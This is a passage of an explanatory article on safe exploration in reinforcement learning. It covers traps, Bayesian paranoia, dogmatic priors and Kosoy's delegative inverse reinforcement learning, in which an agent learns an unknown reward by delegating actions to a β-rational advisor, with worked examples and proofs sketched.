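# Bayesian agents that learn a reward function from an advisor while exploring safely

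## Why a learner in an unknown world can be too timid or too bold

Safe exploration is the problem of how a machine can learn about an unfamiliar world by acting in it, without doing something it cannot undo. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. Delegative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical framework that Vanessa Kosoy introduced in 2017, deals with a hard version in which the learner knows neither how its world works nor what it ought to achieve there. The learner may sometimes let a trusted advisor act in its place, because without one it can fail by being either too timid or too bold.

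An agent is a learner that chooses one action per round from a finite list and sees an observation in return. Its environment is whatever produces the observations. In the standard setting, the agent also receives a reward between 0 and 1 each round, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. A policy specifies the probability of each next action for every history of past actions and observations. Many results concern a simpler kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a list of states and where the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

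An agent that runs forever could collect infinite reward under both a good policy and a mediocre one, so theorists usually discount future rewards. A reward n rounds away has weight γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. About 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. This number is called the horizon t, and the weight is roughly e^(−n/t). Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ gives a utility between 0 and 1. A reward of 0.5 in every round has utility 0.5 at any horizon.

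Regret is the expected utility of the best policy for the actual environment minus the expected utility of the agent's policy. This compares the agent with one that knew the environment from the start. The agent learns the environment if regret shrinks to 0 as the horizon grows. If utility is instead the sum of rewards over T rounds, the corresponding condition is that total regret grows more slowly than T. Linear regret, which grows in proportion to T, means the agent loses a fixed share of the available reward however long it runs.

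### Two worlds and one chance to tell them apart

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces linear regret on any agent that reaches it. In its example, the agent starts in a state where it receives a reward of 1 each round for as long as it takes action a. Action b moves it to a second state, which it can never leave and where the reward is always 0. Another world is identical except that a and b are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in has to choose an action without knowing which one leads to the trap.

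Let q be the probability that some algorithm picks a in the first round. The algorithm has seen nothing yet, so q is the same in both worlds. In the first world, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − q and then misses a reward of 1 in each of the remaining T − 1 rounds, so its expected regret is at least (1 − q)(T − 1). In the second world, the same reasoning gives at least q(T − 1). These two bounds add up to T − 1, so in at least one of the worlds the expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2, which is linear in T. Learning in later rounds doesn't help, because the algorithm has to make its first choice before it has any information. Choosing by a fair coin minimizes the worst-case regret, but it still loses about half the available reward on average in each world.

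The same construction appears in a different field, the control of systems with uncertain dynamics. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, use a starting state, a state that gives a reward of 1 forever and a state that gives 0 forever. They prove that every policy, even one that uses everything the agent has seen, has an average regret of at least 1/2 in one of two possible worlds. They attribute this to the agent passing through the starting state only once, so it can never apply what it learned there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

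### How a Bayesian agent comes to refuse for ever

A Bayesian agent chooses its actions using a prior, which is a set of hypotheses about the environment with a probability for each. After every observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule into a posterior. Its policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility averaged over the prior. With a prior of 0.9 on the first of Kosoy's worlds, the agent plays a, which is the best choice given its beliefs, but it loses almost everything if the second world is the real one.

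A policy can thus be Bayes-optimal, meaning best on average over the agent's beliefs, without satisfying a regret bound, which must hold in each environment separately. AIXI, the idealised agent of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments. But it satisfies no regret bound over that class, as Kosoy notes in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, because the class contains pairs of worlds like the one above. Traps also make the Bayes-optimal policy intractable to compute, even for a handful of deterministic MDPs with few states.

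A Bayesian agent decides whether to risk a trap by comparing expected rewards. Suppose it has a familiar action that gives a reward of 0.5 every round and another action it has never tried. With probability 1 − p, the new action gives a reward of 1 every round forever, and with probability p it leads to a trap where the reward is always 0. The new action's expected reward is 1 − p per round, compared with 0.5 for the familiar one, so the Bayes-optimal agent tries it when p is below one half.

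If p = 0.6, trying the new action is worth 0.4, so the agent stays with its 0.5 and learns nothing about the new action. The posterior probability of a trap remains 0.6, so the agent makes the same choice in every later round. If the new action is good, the agent gives up half of the attainable reward in every round and never finds out. This lasting refusal is called Bayesian paranoia. If p = 0.4, trying is worth 0.6, so the agent tries the new action in the first round and has a 40% chance of ending in the trap.

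The agent's expected regret under its own prior is 0.2 in both cases. At p = 0.6, it avoids the action and loses 0.5 if the action was good, which has probability 0.4. At p = 0.4, it takes the action and loses 0.5 if the action was a trap, which also has probability 0.4. The prior determines which of the two errors the agent risks, and no calculation from that prior can rule out both.

Patience does not help here, because the comparison does not depend on the horizon. It would help a great deal if the mistake were reversible. If the bad version of the new action gave no reward for one round and the agent could then return to its 0.5, the agent would try the action whenever p was below 1/(2 − γ). This threshold is about 0.99 for γ = 0.99 and approaches 1 as the horizon grows, so a sufficiently patient agent would try almost any action it could reverse.

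An agent with a short horizon can stop exploring even where there is no trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a case with discount factor γ = 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a prior probability of 1/2 that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.5875, so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early. But if it tries that action at round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the date will never come. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the safe 0.5, so the agent stops exploring for good.

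Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much all this depends on the prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy π, sensible or not, they construct what they call a dogmatic prior. This prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, but a Bayes-optimal agent using it follows π because it expects deviating to lead to low reward.

The construction starts by averaging over an ordinary prior of this kind to get a mixture environment ξ. Leike and Hutter then add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior gives ν weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2 for small ε, which rescale to 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that deviating would end all reward. The expected value of deviating is then at most 0.0099, so the agent follows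 π as long as the expected value of doing so is above 0.01. Experience never corrects this belief, because ν and ξ produce the same observations with the same probabilities until the agent deviates.

The dogmatic agent can do worse than chance. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, π might be a policy that gets every third bit right. The agent then averages 1/3 per bit forever, while guessing by coin flip would average 1/2. Leike and Hutter point out that Bayesian agents in general, not just AIXI, are vulnerable to this problem if the prior can be reweighted freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture, by giving each environment a far more probable copy that differs only in penalizing deviations from π.

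Leike and Hutter agree that such a prior is unnatural, but it is hard to rule out in a principled way. A prior over computable environments depends on a choice of programming language, and one could require that programs in this language translate into some reference language and back with few extra bits. Translating from the reference language to the dogmatic one adds only about log₂(1/ε) bits, or about seven for ε = 0.01. Translating the other way adds roughly the length of a description of π, so the requirement does little to exclude dogmatic priors with a simple π. Someone would also still have to choose the reference language.

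The result has two exceptions. It does not apply to an agent that cares only about the next reward, because a threat about the future does not affect its choices. And in ergodic MDPs, where the agent can get from any state to any other, a Bayes-optimal agent whose horizon grows without bound does learn to act optimally. This fits the arithmetic above, where greater patience removed the agent's timidity once mistakes were reversible.

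### What it costs to try everything

Leike and Hutter attribute the trouble to a lack of exploration: a discounting agent has to start exploiting what it knows early on, and any bias from its prior then remains. The natural remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Such agents are commonly judged by asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges to the best value attainable from its current position. The weak version requires this only on average over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that attains the strong version when the horizon is bounded, although Leike and Hutter had earlier listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible.

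This standard is lenient because it applies "from wherever the agent then is." In a trap, every policy is equally bad, so an agent stuck there counts as optimal. Cohen and colleagues proved that even this standard is incompatible with caution.

Their theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven. It says that there is no way to get a value that approaches the maximum and stays there. Under this assumption, they show that if a recognisable kind of situation comes up infinitely often, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every computable course of action of finite length in that situation infinitely often.

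Suppose the agent stopped after, say, twelve tries. Then consider a second environment, identical to the true one except that a thirteenth try brings a reward of 1 in every round from then on. This environment is computable, so the agent has to do well in it too. But the agent never makes the thirteenth try, so it never sees any difference between the two environments. In the second one, it keeps collecting less than the maximum reward even though one more try would secure the maximum from then on, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

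If the agent keeps getting the chance to take a course of action that would destroy it with probability at least ε, it takes that course again and again. With ε = 0.01, the probability of surviving a hundred tries is at most 37%, and the probability of surviving a thousand is below 0.005%. So, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer harm itself. They prove a slightly weaker version of this result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

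This proof and the one about dogmatic priors use nearly the same construction, an environment that matches the familiar one until the agent does something new. A Bayesian agent that believes strongly enough that the new action leads to hell never tries it. An agent that must do well in every environment has to try it, in case it leads to heaven. Until it does, the agent cannot rule out either possibility by observation alone.

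Agents that must succeed in every computable environment are an extreme case. In the online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, and so can do well without exhaustive trials. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection has some force, because it shows that knowledge the agent has before it acts would help. A Bayes-optimal agent has such knowledge in its prior and may well decline to jump off the cliff, but whether it avoids the right actions depends on that prior.

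### Assuming the danger away

Most regret bounds in reinforcement learning avoid these problems by assumption, commonly that the environment has no traps. Wang and Si use a standard precise version of this assumption, called weak communication. It requires a core set of states within which the agent can get from any state to any other, and the agent must eventually leave all the remaining states, whatever it does. The best long-run average reward is then the same from every starting state, and no mistake can lower it. Some algorithms achieve regret that grows roughly like √T over T rounds, so the loss per round tends to 0.

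The guarantee no longer holds if the world contains something breakable. Cohen and colleagues compare assuming a world without catastrophes to assuming Gaussian noise. An algorithm built for Gaussian noise usually does only slightly worse on real noise, whereas one built for a world without catastrophes may fail catastrophically in a world that has them. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for low regret over sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they come across when run in worlds with traps.

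The other choice is to divide time into episodes and reset the world to its starting state after each one. This solves the problem in the two-world example. With a reset every hundred rounds, an agent that picks the wrong action loses at most one episode and plays correctly from then on. This works well in a simulator, and much of the field trains its agents this way.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) gives an idea of how much a robot can depend on resets while learning. In the benchmark, a simulated robot arm learned to move objects on a table, with the targets shifted closer and closer to the edge. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95, while with resets it stayed at zero. Shaik and Venkataraman then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run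 ended in an irrecoverable state. The task was otherwise the same, so irreversibility accounts for the difference. Methods designed to learn without resets, and some designed for safety, also got stuck in the benchmark's simpler navigation task. One planner eventually found a fast route across the danger zone, but also got stuck in some runs while still exploring.

Outside a simulator, someone must be able to reset the environment. Kosoy gives spaceship control, surgery and rescue work as examples where this is impossible, when no simulation is faithful enough to train in. Some researchers keep the episodic idea without a physical reset by comparing the agent in each period with the best it could still do given its earlier errors. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, since all its actions are equally good from there on.

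If neither assumption holds, the agent needs knowledge that it did not get by trying things. Its designers can make it plan for the worst world it finds plausible, which makes it safer but even more timid. Or they can give it what people already know. People can seldom write all of that knowledge down, because much of it is intuitive, so Kosoy prefers to keep a person available to whom the agent can delegate actions.

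### When the reward is unknown too

So far, the agent could observe its rewards. If it had chosen wrongly in the two-world example, it would have learned this from the zero rewards, though too late. Many goals provide no such signal. *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* mentions the number of people who suffer from malaria, which an agent might be meant to reduce but does not directly observe.

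An agent that cannot observe its reward can fail to learn what to do, even in a harmless world. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy describes a problem in which the agent knows exactly how its actions change the state, and nothing irreversible can happen. The agent has two hypotheses about the reward, each of which implies that it should always take a different action, and no observation provides evidence about which is true. If the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0, an agent that divides its time evenly between the two actions loses half of the attainable reward under either hypothesis. Any other division loses more than half under one of them.

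The usual assumptions, that the world has no traps or that the agent can reset, don't help when the agent doesn't know its reward function. This world already has no traps, and a reset leaves the agent just as ignorant. More exploration doesn't help either, because the world itself contains no evidence about the reward. That evidence has to come from somebody who knows what the agent is for, and one possible source is that person's choices.

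## How an agent hands an action to an advisor

In Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (DIRL, 2017), the agent can let an advisor act in its place in any round, and it learns from the advisor's choices. In the basic version of DIRL, the advisor knows both the environment and the reward function.

The sets of possible actions and observations are both finite. A history is the full record of actions and observations so far. An environment gives the probability of each possible observation, given a history and the next action. A reward function assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. An environment and a reward function together form a universe. Unlike an MDP, this setup doesn't require a set of states. The next observation and the reward can both depend on something the agent did a thousand rounds ago.

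The utility of a history is again the discounted sum of its rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Kosoy chose this form of discounting mostly for convenience, and nearly all the results hold for other forms.

### One round with the advisor and one without

DIRL adds an action, ⊥, that the agent takes to delegate to the advisor. If the agent takes an ordinary action a instead, the environment produces an observation o with a probability that depends on a and the history so far. The agent sees o, and the advisor does nothing in that round.

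If the agent picks ⊥, the advisor must choose an ordinary action b and cannot hand the turn back. The advisor's choice can be random and can depend on the whole history, including who chose each action. The environment responds to b exactly as if the agent had chosen it. The agent then sees b and the observation o.

The agent sees no reward in either case, and it doesn't see how likely the advisor was to choose something else. The reward still counts towards the agent's utility, and it depends only on the actions and observations, not on who chose the actions. A poor choice by the advisor therefore lowers the agent's utility as much as the same choice by the agent. Delegating carries no separate penalty, though Kosoy notes that the proofs need little change if one is added.

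Kosoy gives a toy example with three actions. One leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever, one gives nothing in the current round but does no harm, and one gives a reward of 1. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it has six hypotheses. If it considers them equally likely and acts alone, its first move has a one in three chance of ending in the trap. The agent can also delegate to an advisor who almost never takes the fatal action but takes the useless one nearly as often as the good one. An agent that always delegated would get only about half of the attainable reward. Kosoy's agent delegates for a limited time, then repeats the action the advisor took most often. Its utility approaches 1 as the horizon grows, so it does much better than the advisor.

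Suppose that one universe rewards the action "left" and another, with the same environment, rewards "right". The agent can't learn which universe it is in from its own actions, but it can learn this from an advisor who picks the rewarded action 60% of the time. Each time the agent delegates and sees "left", the odds in favour of the first universe rise by a factor of 1.5, and each time it sees "right", they fall by the same factor. If the odds start even and the advisor picks "left" 60 times out of 100, they end at 1.5²⁰, which is more than 3,000 to 1.

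Ordinary observations can affect the agent's beliefs about the reward only if its prior links those observations to the reward. For example, if an agent starts out believing that a machine in a hospital is probably there to heal people, seeing hospital beds would give it evidence about its reward.

A hypothesis in DIRL therefore has to include a model of how the advisor behaves, as well as a universe. Kosoy treats the advisor mathematically as part of the environment, so for the agent ⊥ is one more action with a random result. A universe with an advisor is then itself a universe, with this extra action and slightly richer observations, so general theorems about learning apply to it without modification.

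### A different policy for each horizon

Kosoy judges agents by their regret as the horizon grows. A metapolicy is a family of policies, one for each horizon t. It learns a universe if the regret of its policy for horizon t, measured on the scale from 0 to 1, goes to 0 as t grows. A class of universes is learnable if a single metapolicy learns every universe in it. The choice of policy can depend on the horizon but not on the universe.

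The more usual definition of regret requires a single fixed policy to serve all horizons. The difference came up in the comments on Kosoy's post. A reader pointed out that an advisor who sometimes makes random mistakes has a positive probability of walking into a trap, and concluded that an agent relying on this advisor must have linear regret.

Kosoy replied that this is true of a fixed policy. If such a policy has a fixed probability p of entering a trap, its total regret over a horizon t is at least of order pt. With p = 0.01, the expected loss is about 10 rounds' worth of reward at a horizon of 1,000 and about 10,000 at a horizon of a million, or 1% of the total in both cases. But in DIRL, the policies of both the agent and the advisor can change with t. If the probability of a trap were 1/√t, for instance, it would be about 3% at a horizon of 1,000 and 0.1% at a horizon of a million.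 The expected loss would still grow, from about 32 rounds' worth of reward to 1,000, but its share of the total would approach 0 as t increased.

"Learning" here is defined by comparing agents with different horizons, not by whether one agent makes fewer mistakes as it gets older. A more patient agent may need a more careful advisor, and Kosoy's condition on the advisor, β-rationality, specifies how careful. People plausibly take more care when more is at stake, but the theorem has to assume this. Somebody also has to choose the horizon in advance. The algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper has the same limitation. Its parameters depend on the discount factor, so it has no guarantee for an agent that runs much longer than planned.

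Any single universe is learnable by this definition, because the metapolicy can use the best policy for that universe at each horizon. A fixed policy can fail even when the universe is fully known. For example, suppose the agent's first action commits it permanently to one of two streams of reward. Time is divided into blocks, each ten thousand times as long as everything before it. One stream gives a reward of 1 in the odd-numbered blocks and 0 in the others, and the other stream does the reverse. Some horizons put nearly all the weight on an odd block and others on an even one. A fixed policy cannot base its choice of stream on the horizon, so at infinitely many horizons it loses about half or more of the attainable reward.

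### What a Bayesian agent can learn

A class is learnable if some metapolicy works for it, but that metapolicy need not use Bayesian reasoning. Kosoy's Proposition 1 shows that if a learnable class is countable (its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), a Bayes-optimal agent also learns it with any prior that gives every universe in the class a positive probability.

The proof compares the Bayesian agent with a metapolicy π* that learns the class. The prior probabilities add up to 1, so for any small ε > 0, some finite list of universes has more than 1 − ε of the total probability. Because the list is finite, there is a horizon beyond which π* has a regret of at most ε in every universe on the list. Beyond that horizon, the average regret of π* over the prior is at most 2ε. The universes on the list contribute at most ε, and the others contribute at most ε because their regret can't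 exceed 1 and their total probability is below ε.

A Bayes-optimal agent has the lowest possible average regret over its prior, so its average can't be above 2ε either. Kosoy's proof also covers agents within ε of this optimum, which raises the bound to 3ε. Regret is never negative, so no single universe can contribute more than the whole average. If a universe υ has prior probability ζ(υ), the agent's regret in υ is therefore at most 3ε/ζ(υ). As the horizon grows, ε can shrink to 0 while ζ(υ) stays the same, so the regret in υ goes to 0.

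The division by ζ(υ) can make learning very slow. With ε = 0.0001, the regret in a universe with a prior probability of 1% is at most 0.03. If the prior probability is one in a million, the same ε gives a bound of 300, which is useless because regret never exceeds 1. The agent will learn this universe too, but Proposition 1 does not give the horizon at which this happens.

By Proposition 2, a countable class of universes is learnable if every finite subset of it is. To see why, we can number the universes and, for each k, take a metapolicy that learns the first k of them. From some horizon t_k onwards, its regret is at most 1/(k + 1) in each of those universes, and we can choose the horizons t_k so that they increase without limit. We then build a combined metapolicy that uses the k-th one at horizons between t_k and t_(k+1). Between t_99 and t_100, for example, its regret is at most 0.01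 in each of the first 99 universes, with no guarantee for the rest. As the horizon grows, every universe is eventually covered, and the bound on the regret in that universe goes to 0.

This construction would make no sense for a single fixed policy. The metapolicy changes only between horizons, so an agent with a given horizon follows the same one throughout.

Kosoy's main theorem about DIRL uses both propositions. The hard part is designing an agent that can handle any finite list of universes and their advisors. Kosoy's agent does this by delegating whenever every action seems likely to lose too much utility. Proposition 2 then extends the result to countable classes, and Proposition 1 extends it to all Bayes-optimal agents with a suitable prior. Those agents need not follow Kosoy's rule; they delegate when doing so raises their expected utility, which the theorem implies is enough.

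Proposition 1 also shows that Bayesian paranoia can last however long the horizon only if no agent can learn the whole class. A Bayes-optimal agent that refuses a good action at every horizon loses a fixed share of the attainable reward in a universe to which its prior gives positive probability, and this can't happen if the class is learnable.

This holds in the earlier example, where a familiar action is worth 0.5 per round and a new one either gives 1 forever or is a trap. Suppose an agent first tries the new action when a share w of the total weight remains. If the action is a trap, the agent loses 0.5w. If it is good, the agent has lost 0.5(1 − w) by waiting. These losses add up to 0.5, so no policy can make both small.

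The same reasoning explains the dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter, because the class of all computable environments is not learnable. In a learnable class, a badly skewed prior can delay learning but not prevent it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a rule of thumb that a class is learnable if no mistake made over a short period does too much harm in any of its environments. Traps violate this condition, and the same text calls it a big open question what an agent should do when there may be traps.

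DIRL makes some of these classes learnable by adding an advisor. In the example with the new action, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being a trap. The advisor takes the action half the time if it is good, and once in a million times if it is a trap. The agent delegates for up to ten rounds. If the advisor never takes the action, the probability that it is good falls from 0.4 to below 0.1%. If the advisor does take it, the odds that it is good are at least 650 to 1. Ten rounds of delegation lose almost no reward over a horizon of 10,000, so the agent can do well whether the action is good or a trap. The regret goes to 0 only if the agent delegates for longer as the horizon grows and the advisor's risk of taking a fatal action shrinks.

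### Earlier learners that asked for help

Learners that ask for help are older than DIRL. In *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), a student asked a teacher what to do whenever its confidence was low. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) explains that Clouse measured confidence by the gap between the student's highest and lowest estimates of its actions' values. The student also received rewards, so the teacher's advice could speed up its learning but was not its only source of information about the goal.

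In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), Amir, Kamar and colleagues tested Clouse's rule in the video game Pac-Man. Students that asked for help learned faster than students without a teacher, but students did best when a teacher watched constantly and corrected important mistakes. After 200 training games, these students averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best method. Amir and colleagues point out that a beginner may not know enough to recognise a critical position. This would be far more serious in a world with traps, where an agent can't recover the way Pac-Man can by starting a new game after a ghost catches him. A Bayesian agent can be wary of an action it has never tried if its prior includes the danger. As far as Kosoy knew in 2019, nobody had previously proved a regret bound for agents that ask for help.

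DIRL also builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who is presumably pursuing it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a game between a human and a robot, known as CIRL. In each round, both players see the state of the world and choose an action, and each sees what the other did. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. Kosoy describes DIRL as a special case of CIRL in which the human is the advisor, whose action takes effect only when the robot delegates. However, the robot in CIRL is uncertain only about θ, whereas the agent in DIRL also has to learn how its environment works.

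The human in CIRL has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human can make two items, which may be paperclips or staples, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 and a staple 0.48. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot with no prior idea of the values would conclude that paperclips are probably much more valuable and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.04 but can signal that the values are close, so that the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell made the same point about everyday behaviour, saying that people act differently when they know a robot is learning from them and that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning ignores this.

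DIRL has no such signalling, because each hypothesis specifies in advance how the advisor behaves. The agent loses some of the benefit of teaching, but the advisor doesn't need to work out what the agent will infer from each choice. The best solution to a CIRL game assumes that the human and the robot could coordinate perfectly before the human learned θ.

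## What the advisor's choices must reveal

Kosoy's theorem about DIRL requires the advisor's choices to depend on the reward, because an advisor who chose at random would teach the agent nothing about the reward. The advisor may make mistakes, as people do, but the more value an action loses, the more rarely the advisor may take it.

Let V be the highest expected utility that any policy can attain after a given history, again scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let Q(a) be the highest it can attain if the next action is a. V is then the largest of the Q(a). The loss of action a is V − Q(a), the expected utility given up by taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. A single round has a weight of about 1/t, so an action that forgoes one reward of 1 and does no other harm has a loss of about 1/t. An action that leads into a trap, when a reward of 1 per round was available, has a loss of about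 1.

Let α(a) be the probability that the advisor chooses a at this history, and max α the probability of the advisor's likeliest action. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls an advisor strictly β-rational if, at every history and for every action a,

α(a) ≤ exp[β(Q(a) − V)] · max α.

The exponent is 0 for an optimal action, so the inequality doesn't restrict it. For any other action, the maximum permitted probability falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time the loss grows by 1/β. The most likely action a must be optimal, because α(a) equals max α and the inequality can then hold only if Q(a) = V.

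Kosoy's inequality is only an upper bound, so the advisor may be more careful than it requires, and a perfect advisor satisfies it for every β. If several actions are equally good, the advisor may ignore all but one of them. Much of the literature on inverse reinforcement learning uses a narrower model called Boltzmann rationality, or softmax, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp[βQ(a)]. A Boltzmann-rational advisor satisfies the inequality with equality.

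The table shows what the condition permits for a horizon of a million rounds and β = 31,600.

| Loss of the action | Highest permitted probability, relative to the likeliest action |
|---|---|
| 1 round's reward | 97% |
| 10 rounds' reward | 73% |
| 100 rounds' reward | 4% |
| 1,000 rounds' reward | about 2 in 10¹⁴ |
| All future reward | e^(−31,600), which is below 10^(−13,000) |

The advisor can be nearly indifferent to errors whose loss is much smaller than 1/β, but almost never makes errors whose loss is much larger. A loss of 1/β equals t/β rounds of reward, or about 32 rounds here.

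### How fast β must grow

The theorem concerns a countable list of universes, each paired with an advisor who is β-rational in it. This class of pairs is learnable if β/t^(2/3) increases without limit as the horizon t grows. The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing the agent's own errors against the loss from delegating. For example, β = t^(3/4) qualifies, although the ratio is only about 3 at a horizon of a million and 10 at a trillion.

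Measured in rounds of reward, t/β must grow more slowly than t^(1/3). The errors that the advisor may overlook can therefore grow in absolute terms with the horizon, while their share of the total shrinks. The requirement only limits growth, so it doesn't determine how large β must be at any single horizon.

Kosoy illustrates the requirement with an environment where the reward depends only on the last action and observation. Suppose the advisor applies a softmax to the next reward, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(cr), where r is the action's reward and c is a constant. An action whose reward is 0.5 lower than the best action's is then e^(−0.5c) times as likely to be chosen. Its loss is about 0.5/t, because the reward is 0.5 lower in one round out of about t. Setting e^(−0.5c) equal to e^(−β · 0.5/t) gives β = ct.

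This advisor's β grows in proportion to t, which is faster than t^(2/3). With c = 1 and a horizon of a million, β is a million, compared with 31,600 in the table. The advisor makes the same mistakes at every horizon, but each mistake loses a smaller share of the total reward when the horizon is longer.

The comparison makes the condition look easier to meet than it is, because actions in such an environment don't affect later rewards, so there are no traps. In an environment with traps, the advisor has to consider all future rewards. An advisor who considers only the next reward would take two actions equally often if neither gives an immediate reward, even if one of them is fatal.

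*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), Kosoy's next work on the subject, calls the condition "a rather strong assumption", in particular because it requires the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice. The paper replaces the condition with a much weaker one for agents that can see their reward.

In *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, Kosoy also gives a looser condition for agents that can't see their reward. It uses the advisor's probabilities to define a revealed loss for each action. For instance, an action half as likely as the advisor's most likely action has a revealed loss of (ln 2)/β, whatever its true loss. For any policy, the discounted total of revealed losses must be at least the discounted total of true losses, up to a shortfall that vanishes as the horizon grows. The advisor can therefore underrate some errors if it overrates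 others under the same policy. The required growth of β is unchanged.

Even this version requires the advisor's favourite actions to be good overall. A policy that always takes them has a total revealed loss of 0, so its total true loss must vanish too.

### Learning from an advisor who wastes half the reward

A β-rational advisor can still perform badly, as Kosoy's example with three actions shows. Action 0 is fatal, action 1 is harmless but useless, and action 2 gives a reward of 1. The horizon t is a million, and β = t^(3/4), which is about 31,600.

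Action 0, the trap, loses all the value, so the advisor takes it with probability at most e^(−31,600). But action 1 loses only a millionth of the total, so it may be e^(−0.0316), or 97%, as likely as action 2. An advisor who errs as often as the condition permits takes action 2 in about 50.8% of rounds, so an advisor acting alone is guaranteed only about 0.51 of the attainable value. The guarantee gets worse as the horizon grows. At a horizon of a trillion, action 1 may be 99.9% as likely as action 2, and the guarantee is barely above one half.

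The agent can do better by delegating for the first 40,000 rounds, counting the advisor's actions, and then repeating the most frequent one. On average, the advisor takes action 2 about 20,316 times and action 1 about 19,684 times. The standard deviation of the difference is 200, so action 1 is more frequent in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. The advisor almost certainly never takes action 0, so the agent has no reason to try it.

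The 40,000 delegated rounds carry about 4% of the total weight, and the agent loses roughly half of the reward from those rounds. Its utility is therefore about 0.98, nearly twice what the advisor is sure to get.

The number of delegations needed for a given confidence grows as (t/β)². For β = t^(3/4), this is √t, which is a shrinking share of the horizon. If β grew only like √t, the number would be proportional to t, and the agent would need a fixed share of the horizon to tell actions 1 and 2 apart. In this example, any β that grows faster than √t is enough. The theorem requires somewhat more, but it covers every countable list of universes with suitable advisors.

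Researchers have found the same effect in systems trained purely by imitation. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider an expert who answers at random with some fixed probability and otherwise answers correctly. If there are three possible answers and the expert answers at random 90% of the time, the expert gives the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 30% of the time. A model that copies these proportions is also right 40% of the time, while one that always gives the expert's most likely answer is always right.

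Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, with neural networks trained to predict the next move in games between people. Two networks, one trained only on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, both reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always played the move to which they gave the highest probability. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. These networks learned from many players whose mistakes partly cancelled out, whereas Kosoy's agent learns from a single advisor whose mistakes cancel out over time.

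This works only if the correct answer is more common than any single error. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew a fifth of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly. But Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote can be wrong. β-rationality rules this out by assuming that the advisor's favourite action is never an inferior one.

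*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that when the person giving orders is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the reward from those orders and acts on its estimate can always do better than one that simply obeys.

The number of questions a learner must ask depends on how clearly the expert prefers one action. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that can question a noisy expert and tries to match a policy that always takes the expert's favourite action. The learner asks only when it is unsure which action the expert favours. The paper's bound on the number of questions contains a term that grows with the inverse square of the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the expert's two most likely actions. The margin in Kosoy's example is only about 0.016, which is why the agent has to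 delegate thousands of times.

β-rationality adds a link between this margin and the stakes. If two actions are almost equally likely, choosing the wrong one costs little in that round. But the loss adds up if the same choice keeps recurring, and an agent that took action 1 in every round would end up with nothing.

### The risk and the cost of delegating

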